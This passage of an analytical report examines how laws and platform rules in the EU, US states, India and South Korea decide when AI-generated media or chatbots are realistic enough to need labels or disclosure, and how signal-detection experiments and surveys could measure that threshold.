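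The provider has to show that the AI is obvious. Pointing out that everyone knows chatbots exist is not enough, since people may know this and still not recognise one. A robotic voice or visible machinery makes the AI more obvious, while a human profile picture makes it less so. Coding assistants available only to professional developers qualify for the exception, as do computer-controlled characters in a single-player game. Helpdesk chatbots whose replies people may mistake for a human's do not qualify, nor do robot pets that closely resemble real animals.

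The Commission adds that providers cannot rely on the exception if the public can reach the system and this public includes vulnerable people for whom the AI is less obvious. Suppose that 90 per cent of the people who use a shop's chatbot are adults who realise at once that it is AI, and 10 per cent are children who do not. The average user finds it obvious, but the provider still cannot rely on the exception because of the children. The average user's perception therefore decides the matter mainly for closed audiences, such as a company's trained staff.

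Few providers are likely to dispute this, because in most cases they can instead show one prominent notice before the conversation starts. They must also design a chatbot to disclose what it is whenever someone asks or the conversation suggests that the person is confused. That requirement depends on what the actual user appears to believe, not on what a hypothetical user would believe.

In the EU, a business or public body that uses AI to make a deepfake must label it visibly. The European Commission says the maker must judge whether content would falsely appear authentic by considering the different kinds of people who may foreseeably see it, rather than an average person. Content may meet this test even if it would mislead only the more vulnerable part of that audience.

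The maker only has to consider audiences it can foresee. A company that shows a video only to subscribers, or puts it in a staff newsletter, does not have to plan for a stranger reposting it to millions. The same clip could therefore need a label on a public website but not in a newsletter for specialists.

A deepfake must resemble "existing" people, objects, places, entities or events, but the Commission includes anything that could plausibly exist. An invented man in an invented street can therefore qualify, though an elephant driving a car cannot. This leaves false appearance as the main criterion separating deepfakes from other AI content.

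The Commission considers context and audience expectations when deciding whether something is a deepfake, so photorealism makes that finding more likely but does not settle it. A film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie is not a deepfake, but a film with a fully AI-generated actor probably is. Viewers know that both films are fiction, but they may wrongly believe that a person gave the AI-generated actor's performance. An advertiser can show a real car against an AI background without a label, but must label an AI image that makes the car look better than it is. Whether the advertiser meant to deceive does not matter in either case.

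A person's doubt can have opposite effects under the two tests. If she cannot decide whether a helpdesk agent is human, the provider must tell her, but if she cannot decide whether a video is real, her doubt may be a reason not to require a label.

### India, South Korea, California and Maine

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. The amended rules cover audio and visual material that appears real and depicts a person or event in a way that is indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event, or is "likely to be perceived as indistinguishable" from one. Services that let people create such material have to label it, and large social media platforms must ask users to declare it when they upload it. The rules don't specify whose perception counts, so it is unclear whether a court should consider a careful adult or somebody glancing at a phone. A regulator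 doesn't have to prove that nobody could tell the difference, because the material only has to be "likely to be perceived" as indistinguishable.

Article 31(3) of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that provide AI-generated sound, images or video to tell people so if the result is difficult to distinguish from reality. This is a lower threshold than indistinguishability, because it includes output that people can often identify. If viewers are right about a set of clips 65 per cent of the time, for example, the clips are distinguishable, but only with difficulty. Most of the images, voices and videos in recent experiments would probably meet the Korean standard, while far fewer would be strictly indistinguishable.

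California and Maine have similar tests for chatbots. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to give clear notice that it is AI if a reasonable person would be misled into believing they were talking to a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose this whether or not a reasonable person would be misled. Maine's 2025 law, which covers trade with consumers, requires a business to give notice if its chatbot may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human.

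The EU requires providers to disclose that people are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, while California requires operators to tell adults only if the chatbot would mislead them into thinking it is human. A chatbot that leaves a reasonable adult unsure would therefore need a notice in the EU, but perhaps not in California. Maine's rule falls between the two because it applies when a chatbot "may" mislead people, and one that leaves people unsure may well mislead some of them.

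### What platforms ask of their users

Platforms use looser wording and apply it to far more material. In March 2024, YouTube began requiring creators to disclose altered or synthetic content that a viewer "could easily mistake" for a real person, place, scene or event. The rule does not cover animation, obvious fantasy or minor edits such as beauty filters. TikTok's 2023 guidelines required users to clearly disclose synthetic media showing realistic scenes. In 2024, Meta told users to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they had created or altered digitally.

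YouTube's wording asks whether a viewer could mistake the content for something real, whereas TikTok's and Meta's describe the content as "realistic" without mentioning the viewer. This may make little difference to a creator deciding whether to tick a box, but it matters more when a moderator reviews that decision. A moderator who watches AI videos all day may recognise them as easily as the frequent chatbot users in Russell and colleagues' study recognised AI articles. If she considers only whether a video looks realistic to her, she will approve unlabelled clips that would deceive most of the audience. Under YouTube's wording, she has to consider whether a less skilled viewer could be deceived.

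Platform rules also carry milder consequences than the criminal laws. A creator usually has to add a label, and the platform may add one itself or penalise creators who repeatedly fail to. A mistaken decision therefore does less harm, which may be why platforms can manage with a vague standard.

| Rule | What the test is | Whose perception | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTECT Act, 2003 | Would conclude that it shows an actual minor | An ordinary person | The image falls under the criminal ban |
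| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Indistinguishable from an authentic depiction | A reasonable person viewing the whole | Publishing without consent can be a crime |
| Minnesota, 2026 | Would believe the intimate part is the person's own | A reasonable person | Fines for suppliers of the tool |
| EU AI Act, chatbots | Not obviously AI | An average member of the foreseeable audience | The provider must inform users |
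| EU AI Act, deepfakes | Would falsely appear authentic or truthful | Possibly only part of the foreseeable audience | The business or public body must label it |
| India, 2026 | Likely to be perceived as indistinguishable | Not named | Labels and user declarations |
| South Korea, 2026 | Difficult to distinguish from reality | Not named | Notice or label |
| California SB 243 | Would be misled | A reasonable person | Notice |
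| Maine, 2025 | May be misled | A reasonable consumer | Notice |
| YouTube, 2024 | Could easily mistake it for real | A viewer | Disclosure by the creator |

### How could anyone prove it?

The simplest method is for the judge or jury to look at the material and decide. This is quick, and courts already decide what a reasonable person would think in many other kinds of case. But jurors in a forgery trial know from the start that the prosecution says the picture is fake. They have to imagine seeing it without that knowledge, which is hard once someone has pointed out a badly drawn hand, so they could underestimate how convincing the picture was.

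When a judge relies on her own eyes, her decision depends partly on how well she can tell real pictures from fake ones. That ability can fall steeply with age, so two honest judges might disagree about the same picture because one is older.

Expert witnesses are more useful for showing that a picture came from a generator than for showing how it looks to other people. The prosecution has to prove that origin under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a forensic analyst may be able to show it. But she might rely on a statistical trace that no viewer could see, and the picture would still be a forgery in the legal sense. A psychologist who studies perception could say more about how the picture looks, for instance that people seldom notice faults in the background. But unless she has tested the picture itself, she is reasoning from other pictures.

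A survey can measure how many people take the material for real. EU consumer law allows such surveys but does not require them. The preamble to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive states that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test" and that courts must use their own judgment. In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a case about claims on egg boxes, the Court of Justice held that a national court can order a survey or an expert report if it finds it particularly difficult to decide whether a claim is misleading. The court must then decide under national law what percentage of misled consumers is enough.

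The Commission wants regulators to read the chatbot exception consistently with this body of law, so a provider will probably not need a survey to show that its chatbot is obviously AI. The case law is a less direct guide for deepfakes, where the Commission has dropped the average-person standard. But when a practice foreseeably affects only a vulnerable group, courts applying the Directive assess it from the perspective of an average member of that group. Regulators could use the same method for deepfakes. This would give "part of the audience" a workable meaning, and an AI video would not count as a deepfake just because a few scattered, very gullible viewers thought it was real.

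American trademark law relies much more on surveys. A company that sues over a similar name has to show that an appreciable number of ordinary buyers are likely to be confused. That number can be well under half of them. In *Exxon v. Texas Motor Exchange* (1980), a federal appeals court treated a survey in which about 15 per cent of people associated the defendant's sign with Exxon as strong evidence of confusion. In *Henri's Food Products v. Kraft* (1983), another court thought a figure of 7.6 per cent weighed against finding confusion. Courts also consider other evidence, so neither figure is a fixed limit.

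Trademark law can accept confusion among a minority of buyers because its purpose is to protect a market in which many people buy the same product. If 15 per cent of a million customers buy the wrong brand, the owner loses many sales. Deepfake labels have a similar purpose, so the same reasoning fits the EU's concern for part of the audience. It doesn't fit the TAKE IT DOWN Act well, because evidence that 15 per cent of people took a picture for real would suggest that most people could tell it wasn't. A jury could hardly find beyond reasonable doubt that a reasonable person could not.

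Suppose a regulator shows 200 people an AI video of a politician and, without mentioning AI, asks what they think they have seen. The results might look like this.

| Viewers | Number | Took it for real |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 160 | 16 (10%) |
| 60 and over | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| All | 200 | 40 (20%) |

The average viewer is not deceived, so the video would probably not meet a test based on a reasonable or ordinary person. It has a good chance of qualifying as a deepfake under the Commission's guidelines, because most of the older viewers believed it. A court that borrowed the trademark approach might also accept 20 per cent, but it would want a control group first. If 5 per cent of that group described an obvious cartoon as real footage, the court would attribute that share to inattention and subtract it, leaving 15 per cent.

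The result for older viewers is not very precise because the sample included only 40 of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 45 to 74 per cent, so fewer than half of all older viewers might believe the video. A regulator who cares about a particular group has to recruit enough of its members, and a sample that mirrors the general population may not include enough.

Proving that the video is "indistinguishable" requires another group, who watch a genuine recording of the politician. If 90 per cent of them took the recording for real, compared with 20 per cent for the fake, people could clearly tell the two apart. The result would be less clear if the figures were 70 per cent for the recording and 65 per cent for the fake. With 200 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 points higher for the fake to 14 points higher for the recording. A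 prosecutor could not use that result to show that people saw no difference, but it would be good evidence under a rule that requires only that most people take the fake for real.

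## How does the threshold move as generators improve and people adapt?

The result of a perception test can change even if the test stays the same. As generators improve, AI output looks more like genuine material and viewers' sensitivity (d′) falls. As audiences become more trusting or more suspicious, their criterion (c) shifts, even if they can distinguish the two as well as before. Both changes can happen at once, and people also learn new clues. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* therefore calls detection a "moving target".

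### Better generators, same test

Comparing experiments from different years is a poor way to measure the fall in sensitivity, because the people, material and questions differ along with the generators. Testing several generators with the same experimental design is better.

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell human writing from the output of two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3. They gave 780 people five passages each, some by human writers and some by one of the models. The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes. Readers identified the source correctly 57.9 per cent of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9 per cent with GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62 to 48 per cent. People who read GPT-3's passages nevertheless felt sure of their answers about as often as people who read GPT-2's.

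In both tests, readers accepted roughly two-thirds of the human passages as human. They accepted 52 per cent of GPT-2's passages and 64 per cent of GPT-3's, which implies that d′ fell from about 0.4 for GPT-2 to about zero for GPT-3. In *Beyond pass or fail*, people likewise found GPT-5's answers harder to pick out than GPT-4's.

*What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) tested 104 German-speaking adults on 25 photographs and 25 AI images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. The AI images came from the five top-ranked models in GenAI Arena, a ranking that combines automatic measures with human ratings. Participants accepted 59 per cent of the photographs as real, and the d′ values in the table use this rate.

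| Generator, in order of ranking | AI images recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 29% | ≈−0.3 |
| Playground v2.5 | 68% | ≈0.7 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 74% | ≈0.9 |
| Playground v2 | 83% | ≈1.2 |
| Kolors | 87% | ≈1.3 |

The higher a generator ranked, the harder its images were to recognise. But each generator supplied only five images, so one unusually convincing image could change its result a lot. After allowing for this, Högemann and colleagues could show only that FLUX.1-dev's images were harder to recognise than those of three of the other four models.

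Participants did not notice that they were misjudging FLUX.1-dev's images. Their average confidence was 65 out of 100 for these images and between 67 and 71 for the others. They were also wrong about FLUX.1-dev's images more often when they felt more confident. People may therefore not realise that a new generator has made their old clues useless.

### Is the public becoming more suspicious?

It is harder to show that the criterion has moved. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) asked two groups which answer they tend to choose when they cannot tell whether an image is real. In one group 70 per cent said "AI", and in the other 89 per cent did.

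Their actual answers, however, leaned clearly towards "real". Overall, participants recognised only 42 per cent of AI images but accepted 78 per cent of real ones, which gives a c of about +0.5. They may have felt sure that most of the AI images were real and applied their suspicious rule only to the few that puzzled them. Asking people how suspicious they are therefore can't replace measuring c.

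Comparing older and newer experiments also leaves it unclear whether people are growing more suspicious. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large cross-country study in which participants consistently rated AI-generated media as more likely to be human-made. In Kim and colleagues' portrait test, people of every age were close to neutral. The difference may be a sign of growing suspicion, or it may only reflect that the first study used a mixed set of media and the second used a narrow set of portraits.

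### How much a rule covers

The two bell curves show what these changes do to a rule that applies when people would take AI output for real. The peak of the AI curve lies d′/2 to the right of the midpoint between the peaks, and the viewer's cut-off lies c to the right of the midpoint. The cut-off is therefore c − d′/2 away from the AI peak, and the viewer takes everything to its left for real:

share of fakes taken for real = Φ(c − d′/2)

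The genuine curve peaks d′/2 to the left of the midpoint, so the share of genuine items she judges to be real is Φ(c + d′/2).

| Share of fakes taken for real | d′ = 2 | d′ = 1 | d′ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting viewers (c = +0.5) | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| Neutral viewers (c = 0) | 16% | 31% | 50% |
| Suspicious viewers (c = −0.5) | 7% | 16% | 31% |

As generators improve, the share of fakes that neutral viewers take for real rises from 16 to 50 per cent, but never goes above 50. A perfect fake, which nobody can tell from a genuine recording, therefore fails a test that requires most people to take it for real, unless viewers lean towards answering "real". Suspicious viewers accept only 31 per cent of perfect fakes and the same share of genuine recordings, so genuine recordings would fail the test too.

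Viewers have to become stricter to stay neutral as generators improve. When d′ is 2, a neutral viewer accepts 84 per cent of genuine items. If she keeps the same standard until fakes are perfect, she will accept 84 per cent of the fakes as well. Her c rises from 0 to +1 because the midpoint between the two curves has moved towards the genuine one. An audience that does not adapt therefore brings far more AI output under the rule than one that stays neutral. Clark and colleagues' readers adapted little, since they accepted about as many human passages when the AI passages came from GPT-3 as when they came from GPT-2.

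Laws and platform rules differ in how much a change of mood affects them.

| Wording | Examples | As generators improve | As viewers grow suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| People would take it for real | PROTECT Act, Minnesota, California | Covers more | Covers less |
| It may mislead people, or would mislead some of them | Maine, YouTube, EU deepfakes | Covers more | Covers somewhat less |
| People cannot tell, or can tell only with difficulty | TAKE IT DOWN Act, India, South Korea | Covers more | Little or no change |
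| It is not obviously AI | EU chatbots | Covers more | Little or no change |

The definitions in the PROTECT Act and the Minnesota law are the most exposed to changes in public trust. If a run of scandals made the public distrust all pictures, a defendant could argue that a reasonable person would no longer believe the picture in question. The EU's definition of a deepfake is less exposed under the European Commission's reading, because some of the audience may still trust pictures after most people have become wary.

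Public suspicion of images will affect how courts apply "indistinguishable" in the TAKE IT DOWN Act unless they treat it as a comparison with authentic images. If a court showed jurors only the forgery and asked whether it looked authentic, their suspicion would influence the answer. Courts can also limit this influence by treating the reasonable person as someone who does not distrust every picture. A court that relies on a survey has less freedom to do this, because the answers reflect how suspicious the public is at the time.

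### Can training restore sensitivity?

Gray and colleagues gave participants about five minutes of training in spotting faults in AI faces. Trained super-recognisers had a d′ of 0.74, compared with about zero (chance) for untrained ones. Trained ordinary participants had a d′ of −0.07, compared with about −0.5 for untrained ones. Training had stopped ordinary participants from judging AI faces to be real more often than real faces, but they still could not tell the two apart.

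Trained people also caught many more fakes. Super-recognisers caught 64 per cent instead of 41, and ordinary participants caught 51 per cent instead of 31. Part of that increase came from a greater readiness to answer "AI", as the criterion c fell from just over +0.3 to about zero in both groups. By the formula, better perception accounts for about half of the super-recognisers' extra catches and a little over a third of the ordinary participants', and the greater readiness accounts for the rest. When participants saw one real and one AI face side by side, where that readiness cannot help, training was associated with a smaller gain, from 54 to 64 per cent correct for super-recognisers and from 42 to 48 for the others.

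*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of training in 1,112 US adults. The most effective was a set of five hints about common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections, each with an example image. People who saw these hints caught 74 per cent of fakes, compared with 61 per cent in an untrained group. The same hints without pictures raised the figure to 69 per cent. Ten practice rounds with feedback but no explanation did not help.

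However, the group trained with pictures accepted 80 per cent of real images, against 84 per cent in the untrained group. These averages imply that sensitivity (d′) rose by about 0.2 while the response criterion (c) fell by about 0.25, so only about a third of the additional fakes caught came from a better ability to tell real from fake. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their training did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their equivalence test was inconclusive and could not rule out a drop of up to nine percentage points in accuracy on real images.

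Kamali and colleagues report that half an hour of instruction raised intelligence analysts' accuracy by nine percentage points, mainly because they accepted more genuine photographs, but that figure is misleading. Half of the analysts judged picture set A before training and set B afterwards, while the others did the reverse. According to the published estimates, one half improved by about 1 point and the other by about 10, and the nine points are the difference between these two gains. Both halves received the same training, so the difference is mostly due to set A being easier.

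The gain was about 8 points on AI images and 3 on photographs, an average of 5 or 6. This is still a real improvement, and it fits the rise in d′ and the small shift towards "AI" in the same experiment. Analysts without experience in digital forensics gained about 9 points and those with more than a year of it gained about 2, although each group had only about ten members.

| Training | Change in d′ | Change in c | Fakes caught |
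|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | +0.71 | −0.34 | 41% → 64% |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary participants | +0.42 | −0.35 | 31% → 51% |
| Geissler and colleagues, hints with pictures | ≈+0.2 | ≈−0.25 | 61% → 74% |
| Geissler and colleagues, hints without pictures | ≈+0.15 | ≈−0.1 | 61% → 69% |
| *Bridging the Gap*, a few examples | ≈+0.5 | ≈−0.1 | 42% → 56% |
| Kamali and colleagues, analysts | +0.36 | −0.12 | ≈78% → ≈86% |

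In every row, people got better at telling the difference and also became more inclined to answer "AI". The illustrated hints raised the share of fakes caught by nearly as much as a few examples did in *Bridging the Gap*, but raised sensitivity less than half as much.

### Will the gains survive the next generator?

Geissler and colleagues tested people again on new images two weeks after training. The group that had seen hints with pictures caught 68 per cent of fakes and the untrained group 64 per cent, a difference that was no longer significant. The effect of training on StyleGAN2 faces lasted longer in another experiment, where people still performed above chance after 20 days. Neither Gray and colleagues nor Kamali and colleagues tested whether the gains they found lasted.

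Forgetting may matter less than the arrival of new generators. Gray, Geissler, Kamali and their colleagues all trained and tested people on generators from the same period, so their results do not show how well the training carries over to later generators. Gray and colleagues expect the effect to shrink as visible faults disappear, and describe a similar case with morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces. Training helped when the pictures still had blurred hair and jawlines. When other researchers removed those faults and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin, training had no effect.

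An outdated clue can also make people worse at spotting AI images than if they had never learned it. One of Geissler and colleagues' hints is that AI images contain incomprehensible text. Högemann and colleagues note that OpenAI's 4o image model already produces coherent text, along with correct shadows and reflections. Someone who learned the hint might take a readable shop sign in a new AI image as evidence that the image is a real photograph.

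Clark and colleagues had little success training people to recognise generated text, even from a model that was current at the time. They gave 1,170 more people instructions, examples or paired comparisons before testing them on GPT-3's text. Only the examples significantly improved overall accuracy, to 55 per cent, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. When d′ is near zero because few visible traces remain, there is little that a short lesson can teach people to look for.

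### Warnings and the liar's dividend

A general warning tells people that fakes are common but not how to recognise them. It can therefore shift their criterion (c) without improving their sensitivity (d′). Suppose viewers with a d′ of 1 watch 1,000 clips, of which 50 are fake, and a warning moves their c from 0 to −0.5. They will believe about 8 fakes instead of 15, but they will also reject about 475 genuine clips instead of 293.

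Broader media-literacy campaigns have a mixed record. Kamali and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' ability to tell false news from mainstream news by 26.5 per cent. The effect did not last, and the tips did not help people who seldom used social media.

Someone caught in a genuine recording can say that it is a deepfake, and the public's knowledge of deepfakes makes the denial easier to believe. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". Better generators increase it even if nobody's criterion changes. By the formula for genuine items, neutral viewers accept 84 per cent of real recordings when d′ is 2 but only 50 per cent when it is zero. If they also become suspicious, with a c of −0.5, they accept 31 per cent.

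*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians involved. Politicians who claimed the story was false kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The claim worked when participants had read a written report of the scandal but largely failed when they had seen a video.

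The result for video is reassuring, but it may be out of date. The data were collected before generators could produce convincing video from a sentence of text, so participants had good reason to think video was hard to fake. If people lose that belief, a politician's denial of a video may start to work as well as a denial of a written report. Only a new experiment could show whether this has happened.

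The same doubt can affect safety decisions. Kamali and colleagues describe an AI image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster that spread online after a small earthquake in December 2025. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services. An operator that learned to ignore such pictures would avoid the next false alarm, but it might also ignore a real photograph of a damaged bridge.

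### Writers who try not to look like AI

People can also change the material that others judge. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces about remote work with the help of a chatbot. He told 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their text, and told the other 9 nothing about this. He then showed 251 judges pairs of texts, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. The judges did not know that both writers had help from a chatbot.

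In 1,999 comparisons, judges picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54.13 per cent of the time. Warned writers had spent about two minutes longer on each piece and exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot. But Tabach found hardly any difference between the two groups' texts in vocabulary, sentence length or use of "I". Most writers had pasted in at least one of the chatbot's replies almost word for word.

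This is weak evidence that people can disguise AI text. Tabach's significance test treats the 1,999 answers as independent, although they concern only 41 texts by 21 people. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked that writer's two texts as human 72 and 76 per cent of the time. Without that writer, the figure for the warned group falls to about 52 per cent, which would probably not be significant even if every answer were independent. The warning may have worked mainly because it led a few people to write for themselves.

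If larger experiments confirm the effect, it will complicate comparisons over time. A student who edits a chatbot's essay to avoid suspicion makes AI text look more human. Human text changes too if a student writes her own essay but removes every dash and formal phrase for fear of a false accusation. Evaluators who compare new AI output with human essays from 2020 would then be using a standard that no longer reflects how people write.

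### Old test results and "obvious" AI

A finding that people can recognise AI output may not hold for the next generator, so a developer cannot rely on it when releasing a new model. People may also learn what to look for, so a finding that they cannot recognise AI output may stop being true as well. Retesting is sometimes impossible. For example, OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, so outside researchers can no longer test whether interrogators who picked it as the human in 2025 would still do so.

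Evaluators can separate improvement in generators from changes in viewers by testing new viewers on old material. Suppose that viewers in 2024 catch 70 per cent of a generator's fakes and accept 70 per cent of real photographs, a d′ of about 1.05. In 2026, a similar group catches 60 per cent of a newer generator's fakes and accepts 50 per cent of the same photographs, a d′ of about 0.25. From these figures alone, evaluators can't tell whether the generator has improved or the viewers have become less perceptive. If the 2026 group also sees the old fakes and catches 85 per cent of them, its d′ for those is about 1.04. The viewers have become more suspicious, but they can still tell the old fakes from photographs about as well as before, so the lower result comes from the better generator.

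Exemptions for obvious AI shrink especially fast as generators improve. The table uses the same 95 per cent standard for "obvious" as the earlier three-judge example, with neutral viewers and equal numbers of AI and genuine items.

| d′ | AI items that are obviously AI | AI items called AI but not obvious | AI items taken for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| 2 | 32% | 52% | 16% |
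| 1 | under 1% | 68% | 31% |
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

When d′ falls from 3 to 1, obvious items almost disappear, although viewers still correctly identify more than two-thirds of the AI items. A company could therefore lose its exemption from telling customers that its telephone assistant is a machine, even though most of them still guess correctly.

The company might reply that nearly every telephone assistant is now a machine, so customers should assume they are talking to one. The arithmetic partly supports this. If 90 per cent of the voices that answer such calls are AI, about 40 per cent of the AI voices would count as obvious even with a d′ of 1. If 95 per cent were AI, all of them would, even with a d′ of zero, because customers would be relying entirely on the odds. But the argument fails under the European Commission's narrow reading of "obvious", which requires more than general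 knowledge that chatbots exist. A company that relies on the exemption because its assistant sounds robotic would have to check whether it still qualifies whenever it installs a more natural voice.

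## When does a perception threshold fit the harm, and when does another trigger fit better?

A perception threshold fits a harm that happens because somebody takes AI output for genuine. If the harm would happen even if everyone knew AI had made the material, the threshold leaves victims unprotected. A legislator then needs a different trigger, such as how the material was made, whom it shows, or what its publisher intended or caused.

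### Fraud and false news

A perception threshold fits fraud best, because fraud works only if the victim believes the fake. *Can You Trust What You See?* cites reports of customers who allegedly sent AI-altered photographs of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds. The platforms could not determine whether AI had produced the pictures.

But a fraudster can succeed with fakes that most people would catch. In the paper's experiment, people judged the kind of photographs that customers and insurers exchange in such disputes, knowing that some were AI-generated. They caught 93 per cent of the pictures from the generator that was easiest to detect and 83 per cent of those from the next easiest. If sellers did equally well, a fraudster who sent them 1,000 refund claims with the easiest generator's pictures would still fool them about 70 times, even though those pictures would clearly fail an "indistinguishable"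 test.

Fraud law already covers fraud committed with fakes. It depends on what the fraudster did and what the victim lost, so a fake that works is still fraud even if it is clumsy. A perception threshold is more useful for duties that apply before anyone has lost money, such as labelling. Even for those duties, a test of whether part of the audience would be misled fits fraud better than a test of whether people can tell the fake from the real thing.

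False news is a harder case, because a viewer can be wrong about where a picture came from or about what happened. A genuine photograph of an old flood misleads people if someone posts it as today's news, and no rule about AI output covers it. A label can tell a viewer that a picture is AI-generated, but she may still believe the claim it illustrates. Interface's *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), a position statement from a European think tank, cites an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. It also cites a study of AI-generated visual disinformation in which no form of correction effectively reduced agreement with the false claims.

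### Intimate images

Part of the harm of a sexual deepfake depends on viewers believing it is real. An employer who mistakes it for a photograph may think the woman in it posed for it. A realism test covers such images and excludes cartoons and crude caricatures.

However, much of the harm does not depend on people believing the image is real. If pupils pass round a photorealistic nude image of a classmate labelled "AI-generated", nobody thinks it is a photograph, but they have still put her on sexual display without her consent, and they can still use the image to humiliate or threaten her. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in 2019 that fake sex videos hijack a person's sexual identity even though they do not show her actual body.

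Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a label may serve as a defence. Interface argues that in Europe, by contrast, a label or mark should not affect whether content is illegal under other laws. It also asked the European Commission to confirm that the AI Act's exemption for purely personal use does not protect people who send sexual deepfakes in private chats to threaten or coerce someone.

Minnesota's ban on nudification services makes the tool the trigger instead of the image. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to one, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. But they kept a realism test, so the ban might not cover a service whose nude pictures of real people looked plainly artificial.

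For sexual images of an identifiable person, a trigger based on consent fits the harm better than a perception threshold. It would apply whenever someone publishes such an image without that person's agreement, however real the image looks. It would also cover more expression, including a satirical drawing of a naked politician, so it would need exceptions and a way to contest mistakes.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act has weak safeguards against malicious removal requests. An analysis from the National Association of Attorneys General reports that the Cato Institute and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative both compare its removal procedure unfavourably with American copyright law, which penalises frivolous claims and lets people file a counter-notice when a platform removes their post. The Act has neither safeguard. If Congress also removed the realism test, platforms would have one fewer reason to reject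 a malicious request.

A 2022 federal law lets victims sue over genuine intimate images, but courts have not settled whether it covers digital forgeries. Some states, including New York, allow lawsuits over both.

### Election deepfakes

American free-speech law gives legislators a reason to write narrow rules for elections. Political expression has the strongest protection, and a law that restricts speech because of its content must usually survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. A perception threshold has so far not been enough to save these election laws, although it seems to narrow them by exempting material that deceives nobody.

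California's AB 2839 covered digitally created or altered election material that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person" to be an authentic record. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down. Judge John Mendez agreed that the state had a compelling interest, and mentioned the 2024 robocalls, allegedly from President Biden, that urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. But the law applied when harm was only "reasonably likely", without proof that anyone had been deceived or injured. It also let almost anyone who received the material sue, and it penalized fakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones.

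His reasoning about parody shows a weakness in the threshold. California argued that parody was safe because it does not pass for an authentic record. But the plaintiffs had used AI to reproduce politicians' voices, ordinary people had mistaken their videos for real ones, and the state had earlier told the court that a voter could have believed a parody of Kamala Harris. A realism test could separate jokes from deception fairly well when imitations were poor, but comedians can now clone their targets' voices, so the test covers more satire as generators improve.

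California permitted parody that carried a disclaimer, but Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and in many videos the required text would have filled the screen.

Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191 in January 2026 for similar reasons. The law covered advertisements that would cause a reasonable viewer or listener to believe that someone had done or said something they had not. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reports her objection that the state could punish people for disregarding a mere risk of harm to a candidate or of a change in voters' behaviour. She also found the law vague, because speakers had to estimate that risk themselves and officials could judge it according to their own biases.

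Park thought fact-checking and public education were less restrictive alternatives. Experts on both sides agreed that education would help people identify political deepfakes, though the state's expert objected, mainly to the expense. Experiments on training are less encouraging. In Geissler and colleagues' study, illustrated hints no longer had a significant benefit after two weeks.

In Montana, a political committee altered photographs of candidates on its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. State law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). In September 2026, a federal judge found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored. The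 ruling stops the state from enforcing the law against the committee and a former legislator during this election, but not against others (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

Minnesota's 2023 ban on election deepfakes remains in force for procedural reasons, which do not establish that it is constitutional. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the ban because a state representative had waited 16 months before asking (Bloomberg Law (2026), *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*). Two months earlier, X Corp. had failed to show that the law could harm it in a way that gave it the right to sue (Weld (2025), *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*).

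Rules for platforms face a separate obstacle in Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Another California law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez struck it down under Section 230 in August 2025. California appealed, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by lawyers for one of the challengers.

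The ruling on AB 2839 suggests narrower triggers. A state could limit its law to false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or to provably false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also allow only candidates who were harmed to sue. None of these triggers depends on whether the material looks real, so they would apply equally well to a text message giving the wrong polling day. Their main drawback is delay, because a candidate who has to prove damage may not win her case until long after the election.

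### Chatbots and attachment

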